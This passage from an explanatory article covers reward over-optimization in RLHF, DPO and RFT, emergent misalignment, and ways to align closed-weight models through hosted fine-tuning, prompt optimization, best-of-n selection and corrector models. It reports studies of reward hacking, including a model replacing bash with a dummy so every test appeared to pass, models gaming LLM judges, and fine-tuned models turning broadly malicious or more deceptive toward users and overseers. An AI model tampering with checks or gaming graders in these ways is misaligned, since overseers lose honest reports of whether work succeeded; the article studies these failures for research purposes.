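According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which had already started training by then, never offered that personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's "reward signal" may not have been a reward model trained on human comparisons, but RLHF can fail in the same way if a reward model learns to favor an irrelevant feature.

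### Over-optimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can produce the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used human comparisons of Reddit summaries to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They used DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

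With all three losses, the win rate rose as the model moved away from the reference model, then fell. When β was low, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of the data, then got worse. This decline began before the models had seen all of the data once, so it wasn't the familiar overfitting that comes from seeing the same examples too many times. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly did so at all.

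The formula from the PPO experiments fitted these curves fairly well. A quadratic function of d fitted about as well, so the results are better evidence for the general shape than for the exact formula.

DPO's training metrics were poor predictors of the decline. A developer can check how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, but this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. The loss didn't predict the win rate either.

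DPO can teach a model to favor length because a longer answer's log-probability sums over more tokens, and training can change each token's contribution. Suppose training makes every token 1% more likely in both a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100. The log-ratios rise by about 3 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the margin grows by 0.2, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If people often chose the longer answer, the model can reduce its loss by favoring length.

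Rafailov and colleagues measured how well response length alone explained variation in the implicit reward. It explained more in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when training kept the model close to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or little room to change relies on the simplest features. A stronger KL constraint may therefore increase reliance on length.

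*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a modified loss made answers 10% to 40% shorter while improving performance. In the Pythia experiments, however, a different length correction didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. Both results can be true because a model can still exploit other misleading cues after one is removed.

### Gaming a grader in RFT

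In its guide to RFT, OpenAI warns that a model may learn to "reward hack" the customer's grader and get high scores without being correct. The guide describes no actual case, and the documented examples come from other systems.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a model when to decline unanswerable questions. GPT-4o judged the model's answers to factual questions by comparing them with reference answers, using a long, example-filled prompt that OpenAI had written for another test. The model learned to game this judge. The researchers did not see this behavior again after switching to a simpler judge, but they had not designed the work as a controlled study of reward hacking.

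Models can also exploit programs that grade their work. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks where cheating was possible. In one environment, the model couldn't overwrite many of the tests or write special cases for them. It eventually replaced bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reported success, so every test appeared to pass.

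In OpenAI's security questionnaire example, o4-mini returned only text, so it couldn't have tampered with the grader's software. But the prompt for the GPT-4o grader ends with o4-mini's explanation, so the wording of that explanation could influence the score. Suppose that two thirds of the labels are right and the explanations score 0.5 on average, which gives a reward of 0.58. If o4-mini learned to write explanations that were no more accurate but scored 0.9, the reward would rise to 0.78. The separate score for labels would stay at 0.67, which would be a warning sign.

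### When narrow training spreads

A bad reward can also affect behavior it never scored. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice. After OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

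They then tested whether reinforcement learning could do this. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, on health, legal, car maintenance and coding questions, using prompted graders that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. For comparison, they trained other models with graders that rewarded accurate answers. To measure side effects, they asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In the models rewarded for wrong advice or insecure code, such answers became more common as training went on, and the effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

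A grader gives only one number per answer, which is much less information than a set of bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the training strengthened a general tendency to behave badly that the model already had. Some of the o3-mini models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character. Inside GPT-4o, they found a pattern of activity associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

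Further training reversed much of the misalignment. The researchers took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives its misalignment score after about 120 examples as 0%, while the paper gives 0.1%. The same number of training steps on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers showed this reversal only after supervised fine-tuning, so it may not work as well on the o3-mini models.

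Rewarding a model for cheating on tests doesn't always have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but were more likely to deceive users and undermine oversight. Anthropic reported much broader misbehavior in 2025 after reinforcement learning on its own coding tasks. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models and got inconsistent results.

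Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broader misbehavior in GPT-OSS-120b or Kimi K2.5, another open model, even though both learned to cheat often. Neither model was immune to misalignment, since supervised fine-tuning had produced it in both. Anthropic and the institute may have found broader misbehavior because they first trained their models on documents describing the cheats, while Yudelson and Ivanov let theirs discover the cheats. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too focused on software.

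A model's cheating can become more harmful even if the model doesn't become malicious in general. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after researchers trained GPT-4.1 on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, its rate of cheating on tasks where cheating required serious harm rose from 28% to 78%.

### Which remedies have evidence

Gao and colleagues found that at any divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like ending training early. This is consistent with InstructGPT's results, in which people gave poor ratings when β was 0, because a run without a penalty can go past the peak in gold reward. But the developer still needs some other measure to find that peak. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on their training settings.

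There is better evidence for collecting new comparisons to fix an inaccurate reward model. In the same experiments, making four passes over the data didn't improve the gold reward, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. Comparisons of the current model's answers are probably most useful, since they can show where the reward model has begun to fail. But new comparisons won't correct a bias in the judges. The thumbs ratings in ChatGPT came from real users, and collecting more of them would probably have rewarded agreeable answers again.

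The case for combining graders is weaker. The GPT-4o update already used several reward signals, and OpenAI thinks the balance between them was part of the problem. A second grader helps if it catches errors the first one misses and has enough weight to matter. Separate scores for each grader can reveal exploitation, as in the questionnaire example, but not if the graders share a weakness.

According to the summary quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Anthropic tested three remedies that worked against misbehavior that spreads: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last removed the wider misbehavior even though the model still learned to cheat. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts was less effective, because the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when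 carrying out tasks on its own. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, studies the opposite approach, rewarding good behavior in realistic situations. OpenAI says that the improvement generalized broadly, but it was assessing its own models.

Human evaluation not used in training is the most direct check, because it can detect a fall in quality while the reward is still rising. GPT-4o is a single case seen in hindsight, but the expert testers noticed something the A/B test had missed. The evaluators also need to judge something other than what the reward measures. For sycophancy, that could mean asking people a week later whether the advice they received was any good.

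## Aligning a model whose weights are closed

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and restore an earlier one because it had the weights of both. A company whose product ran on GPT-4o had no copy of the weights. It could change its prompts or how it used the answers, but it could change the model itself only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### What an outsider can calculate

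Customers usually use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts prompts and returns answers. This is enough for much of the work in RLHF, DPO and RFT. In the security questionnaire example, a customer could ask o4-mini for four answers, grade them and calculate GRPO's advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A customer could also train a reward model for RLHF, since a reward model only has to read finished answers. But none of this makes o4-mini more likely to give the best answer next time, because that takes a gradient step, which changes o4-mini's weights.

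An outsider could compute the DPO loss of a closed model, because the loss depends only on log-probabilities. Suppose an API reported the log-probability of any text a customer submitted, under both an original model and a fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −75, compared with −90 and −60 under the original. The log-ratios are 10 and −15, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 2.5 and the loss is 0.079. The customer can therefore measure how well the model fits this pair but can't update the weights to improve the fit.

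The missing piece is half of the gradient, which the chain rule splits in two:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

Here z stands for the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. The factor ∂L/∂z depends only on those probabilities. In the toy vocabulary, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the developer wants B, ∂L/∂z is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). With a full list of probabilities, the customer could therefore work out which scores should rise or fall, and by how much. The factor ∂z/∂θ is the effect of each weight on each score, and calculating it requires the weights and the model's intermediate values.

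Some methods avoid this calculation. Zeroth-order training, for example, changes the weights slightly at random, runs the model again and checks whether the loss fell. It needs no intermediate values, but it does need permission to change the weights, as does every version of RLHF, DPO and RFT.

Real APIs offer less than the example assumes. Many return only text. Others also report log-probabilities, but typically only for a few of the most likely tokens at each position of an answer the model has just written. DPO instead needs the log-probabilities of two answers that the customer supplies.

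### Levels of access

Customers can use these methods on a closed model without having its weights if a company that has them runs the training. In its Good Vibes Corp example, OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, and its customers could do the same. However, surveys and papers often conclude that these methods don't work on closed models. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) notes that RLHF and DPO typically need direct access to a model's parameters, which customers of GPT-4 or Claude 2 don't have. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) calls methods that need weights infeasible for models behind such APIs.

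It is more useful to ask what kind of access the provider sells.

| Access | What the customer can do |
|---|---|
| Text only | Improve prompts, choose among several answers, correct answers |
| Log-probabilities | Also measure how likely the model finds a token or an answer |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Run the provider's training methods on the customer's data or grader |
| Hosted low-level training | Write the loss and the training loop, while the provider runs the hardware |
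| Downloadable weights | Train, inspect and keep the model |

Full next-token probabilities also allow some control over the answers without training the large model. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a small trained model multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities as the large model writes. The method needs the whole distribution, so it doesn't work with an API that returns only text.

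Tinker, a hosted low-level training service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets customers run DPO, PPO or a method of their own. It trains open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it saves customers from managing hardware but doesn't give them access to a closed model.

### Hosted training in late 2026

Google and Amazon both train some of their closed models for customers. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes training on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. A post on Google's developer forum, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, identifies the method as DPO and, like OpenAI's guide, recommends supervised fine-tuning first. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google also offers a close equivalent of RFT,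 described in *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The customer defines a reward function, which can be a program or a language model.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers RFT through two services, Bedrock and SageMaker. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three models for RFT, including Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. SageMaker also offers DPO, and AWS's *Customization techniques* says that the reward in RFT can come from code or from a language model acting as a judge. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) names the open-weight models that SageMaker added in March.

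| Provider | Method | Models | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DPO | GPT-4.1 mini, for remaining customers until January 6, 2027 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | RFT | GPT-5, in a private beta, until the model's shutdown on December 11, 2026 | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | RFT | o4-mini for existing customers, GPT-5 for approved ones | May–June 2026 |
| Google | DPO | Gemini, including 3.5 Flash | July–August 2026 |
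| Google | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Gemini | August 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | RFT | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B | August 2026 |
| Amazon SageMaker | DPO and RFT | Open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | March–September 2026 |

In this table, only the Gemini models, Nova 2 Lite, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and o4-mini are closed. A customer could download the others and train them anywhere.

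There is little evidence on how well these services work. AWS launched RFT on Bedrock with the announcement *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025). The 66% is a seller's figure and, like the early claims for OpenAI's RFT, means little without the tasks and starting scores.

The usual claim that users can't train a model whose weights are closed is becoming true again for OpenAI's models. OpenAI recommends that users of GPT-4.1 mini switch to GPT-6 Luna, but they will have no self-serve way to train it after January 6.

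### A model that rewrites prompts

A customer who can't train the large model can still train a small one to work with it. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO; Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses preference data to train a model that rewrites each prompt before it reaches the large model.

The researchers took about 14,400 prompts from four public datasets, each with two answers that people or another model had ranked. They gave ChatGPT each prompt with both answers and asked it to describe the differences, then rewrite the prompt to encourage the qualities of the better answer. For example, if a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment and the better answer includes a draft, the rewritten prompt might ask for a short, polite draft with a reasonable explanation.

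They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, to produce the rewritten prompt from the original. In use, this model receives only the user's prompt, so it has to predict what people generally want from such a request. This approach stores the preferences in the small model's weights and leaves the large model's weights unchanged.

To test BPO, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to rewritten prompts with answers to the originals. The table averages their results on four test sets.

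| Model | Rewritten prompt wins | Tie | Original prompt wins | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT) | 54% | 14% | 32% | +22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 25% | 33% | +10.1 |

The paper's abstract describes these gains as a 22% and a 10% increase in win rate, but they are differences between wins and losses. GPT-4's gain was 28 points on one test set but only 2, 4 and 6 on the others. GPT-4 was judging its own answers, and the rewritten prompts often asked for more comprehensive ones. GPT-4 once preferred a rambling answer with a serious factual error because it contained more detail, so human judges might have found a smaller improvement.

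The preference data seemed to matter. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve the prompts, without training on preferences, the gain over the original prompts fell from 22.0 to 4.6, and on one test set the rewritten prompts did clearly worse.

Cheng and colleagues say that BPO outperforms PPO and DPO on Vicuna, an open model. It beat PPO by 13.8 points on the version with 7 billion weights and by 7.9 on the version with 13 billion. It led DPO by only 0.2 and 0.9 points, which is practically a tie, but still impressive for a method that doesn't change the large model.

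When a user asked for a summary, the small model tended to rewrite the passage as well as the instruction, because its training data contained few long prompts. It also failed to learn how to improve math questions. The experiments used older models, and newer ones probably need less help with vague requests. GPT-4 gained less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fits that guess, but two models aren't enough to establish it.

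### Revising one prompt for a whole task

BPO rewrites each prompt separately. Most later methods instead look for one good set of instructions for a task and reuse it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this by trial and error, with a language model proposing the revisions.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training examples. A language model then reads the answers, their scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same examples, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger validation set. It then picks another prompt from the pool and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

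GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those that have the best score on at least one validation example, and favors those that lead on many. This keeps a prompt available if it solves an unusual case, even if its average score is lower. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

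A customer could use GEPA with a grader written for RFT. In the questionnaire example, the feedback could be that the policy mentions encryption only for stored data. GEPA might then add a rule to the prompt that a question needs review if the policy doesn't answer it. GRPO would receive only a score of 0.5 and would have to find the same rule through many small changes to the weights.

Agrawal and colleagues treated GPT-4.1 mini as a closed model and used GEPA, a prompt optimizer, to raise its average score on six tests from 53.0 to 65.2. An earlier prompt optimizer, MIPROv2, reached 58.7. They also compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, whose weights they could train.

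| Test | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025, competition math | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

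GRPO used 24,000 attempts at each task, while GEPA averaged about 3,900, a sixth as many. The abstract's figure of up to 35 times fewer comes from the most favorable test. GRPO barely raised the score on HotpotQA and slightly lowered it on IFBench, so a better-tuned or longer run might have narrowed the gap. GEPA also had written feedback that GRPO couldn't use. The results show that optimizing a prompt can teach a model a task's rules in fewer attempts, but GRPO was clearly better on AIME, where the model needs skill more than instructions.

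*PrefPO* (2026) revises prompts using comparisons between answers, which makes its data more like DPO's. It averaged 0.875 on nine tasks, while GEPA averaged 0.870. This difference gives developers little reason to prefer either method, so they can choose based on whether comparisons or scores are easier to collect.

### Reinforcement learning on the prompt writer

Reinforcement learning can also train the model that proposes revisions. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b. Qwen received ten questions, gpt-oss-20b's answers and whether each answer was right. It then wrote one prompt for the whole task, and its reward was gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on those ten questions with that prompt.

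Reinforcement learning can improve a closed model's answers without access to its weights. GRPO needs the gradient of the log-probabilities from the model that writes the prompts, but it needs only a score from the closed model. The closed model plays the same role as the grader in RFT, which can be any program that returns a number.

The table gives gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with prompts from different writers, none of which had an earlier prompt to revise.

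| Prompt writer | Enigmata, puzzles | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, reasoning | PlanBench, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompt) | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 23% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 22% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5 9B after RLPE | 52% | 28% | 47% |

The trained 9-billion-weight model beat two much larger models and GEPA on puzzles and reasoning. On PlanBench it lost to Claude Opus 5 and GEPA, which scored 51%. Singhal and colleagues report that the prompts also improved models from other families.

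These gains may be larger than a customer would see in practice. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and chose benchmarks where more reasoning helped a lot. A good prompt may have worked partly by making the model think longer, which a customer can often do by changing a setting. All the tasks also had answers a program could check, so the experiment is closer to RFT than to RLHF.

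### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, the customer asks the model for n answers to an unchanged prompt, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The reward model needs only the text, so the customer can train it on human comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

Selection changes the distribution of answers in much the same way as training does, and its KL divergence from the original model is easy to bound. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n falls near position u with a probability n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as high. For n = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over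 the selected answers:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step follows because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. With n = 16, the result is about 1.84.

This formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers give it as the exact value. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5. However many samples the customer takes, the better answer's probability can at most double, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For long answers, where the same text almost never appears twice, the formula is nearly exact.

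Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected answer beats a single ordinary answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The ordinary answer and the n candidates make n + 1 answers, each equally likely to be the best, and the selected answer loses only if the ordinary one is best.

| Answers sampled | Upper bound on KL | Highest possible win rate | Chance of sampling a 1-in-200 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
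| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 2% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 8% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 27% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 72% |

These win rates assume that the reward model is also the judge. If its scores are wrong, sampling more answers can hurt as well as help, as the last column shows. A correct solution that the model writes once in 200 attempts will probably appear among 256 samples, but so will an equally rare flattering or misleading answer. If the reward model scores that answer above everything else, the customer will get it 72% of the time.

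This is the over-optimization seen in PPO, except that it comes from sampling more answers instead of training for longer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this case formally. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that it happens when n is large, and proposes a more cautious selection rule whose results don't get worse as n grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) presents a simple variant that provably prevents it when quality is measured by win rate. A customer can also limit the risk by keeping n small, since most of the possible improvement in win rate comes from the first few samples.

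Best-of-n also affects which prompt is best. Suppose one prompt always produces an answer worth 6 points, while another produces an answer worth 2 or 9 with equal probability. The first prompt is better for a single answer, because the second averages only 5.5. But if we sample four answers and keep the best, the second prompt averages about 8.6. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* therefore optimizes the prompt together with the sampling method.

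### A second model that corrects answers

A customer can also have a small model edit the large model's answer. Ji and colleagues trained such correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights. They collected several open models' answers to 27,000 questions and had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators revise them according to written principles. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the correctors to produce the revised answer from the question and the original answer.

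Ji and colleagues first trained the small model on examples in which the original and corrected answers were identical, so that it would learn to copy before it learned to edit. Copying is useful because many answers need few changes. They argue that correcting an answer is easier than writing one, which is why a small model can help a large one.

The 2-billion-weight corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%. For the 7-billion-weight corrector, the paper reports two different average improvements in helpfulness across 11 models, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results section. The higher figure matches the average for tests of empathy and dialogue summaries, and the lower one matches the average for two sets of safety-related questions.

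The gains also depended on the model. On the summary test, the corrector improved Llama 2 7B Chat by 98.8% but GPT-4 by only 6.2%. A strong model can sometimes edit its own answers better than the corrector can. When GPT-4 criticized and revised its own work, its helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% with the corrector. The corrector improved harmlessness more, by 26.9% compared with 15.3%. The corrector may therefore be most useful for enforcing a policy that the large model doesn't already follow, such as a company's rules on what support staff may promise.

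*Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time, and the large model continues from the corrected text. This can keep an early mistake from affecting the rest of the answer, but the two models have to take turns.

### Compared with changing the weights

Fine-tuning costs money once, while these substitutes add work to every query. A GEPA prompt gives the model more text to process. BPO adds a short prompt rewrite by a small model, and a corrector rewrites the whole answer. Best-of-16 is usually the most expensive, because the large model writes 16 answers and the reward model scores them all.

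For a rough comparison, suppose an optimized prompt is 1,000 tokens long and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens. The prompt then adds $0.001 to each query, or $5,000 over five million queries, the amount at which Microsoft automatically pauses an RFT job. A company with fewer queries may therefore save money with a prompt, even before counting the work of preparing training data.

A prompt can also outlast the model. Customers lose a fine-tuned version when the provider retires its base model, but they can send the same prompt to the replacement. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Correctors, reward models and prompt rewriters also belong to the customer. Keeping copies of prompts is still worthwhile, because OpenAI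 scheduled the end of its stored, reusable prompts for November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own software.

On the other hand, a prompt works only when the customer sends it, and details that look harmless can change its effect. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for additions that would make a prompt worse. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition math from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of filling in its answer. Prompts can affect a fine-tuned model in this way too, but the behavior it has learned doesn't depend on a long set of instructions.

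The most important limit is what the model can already do. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, because the answer has to appear among the n samples. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 16 samples will include a solution less than 0.2% of the time. RFT also needs some successes to learn from, but each update makes them more common, so over a long run the model can go from rarely solving a problem to usually solving it.

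Prompts can supply facts that selection can't reveal, such as the security policy missing from OpenAI's questionnaire prompts, and they are better than training for this. They are less effective when the model understands the instructions but can't carry them out, which may be why GRPO beat GEPA on AIME. A corrector can add something the large model would never have written, but the answer then depends on the small model's ability.

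Customers with access to hosted training can combine it with prompt rewriting. In the BPO experiments on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, DPO alone beat the original model by 18.1 points, while DPO with rewritten prompts beat it by 32.9.
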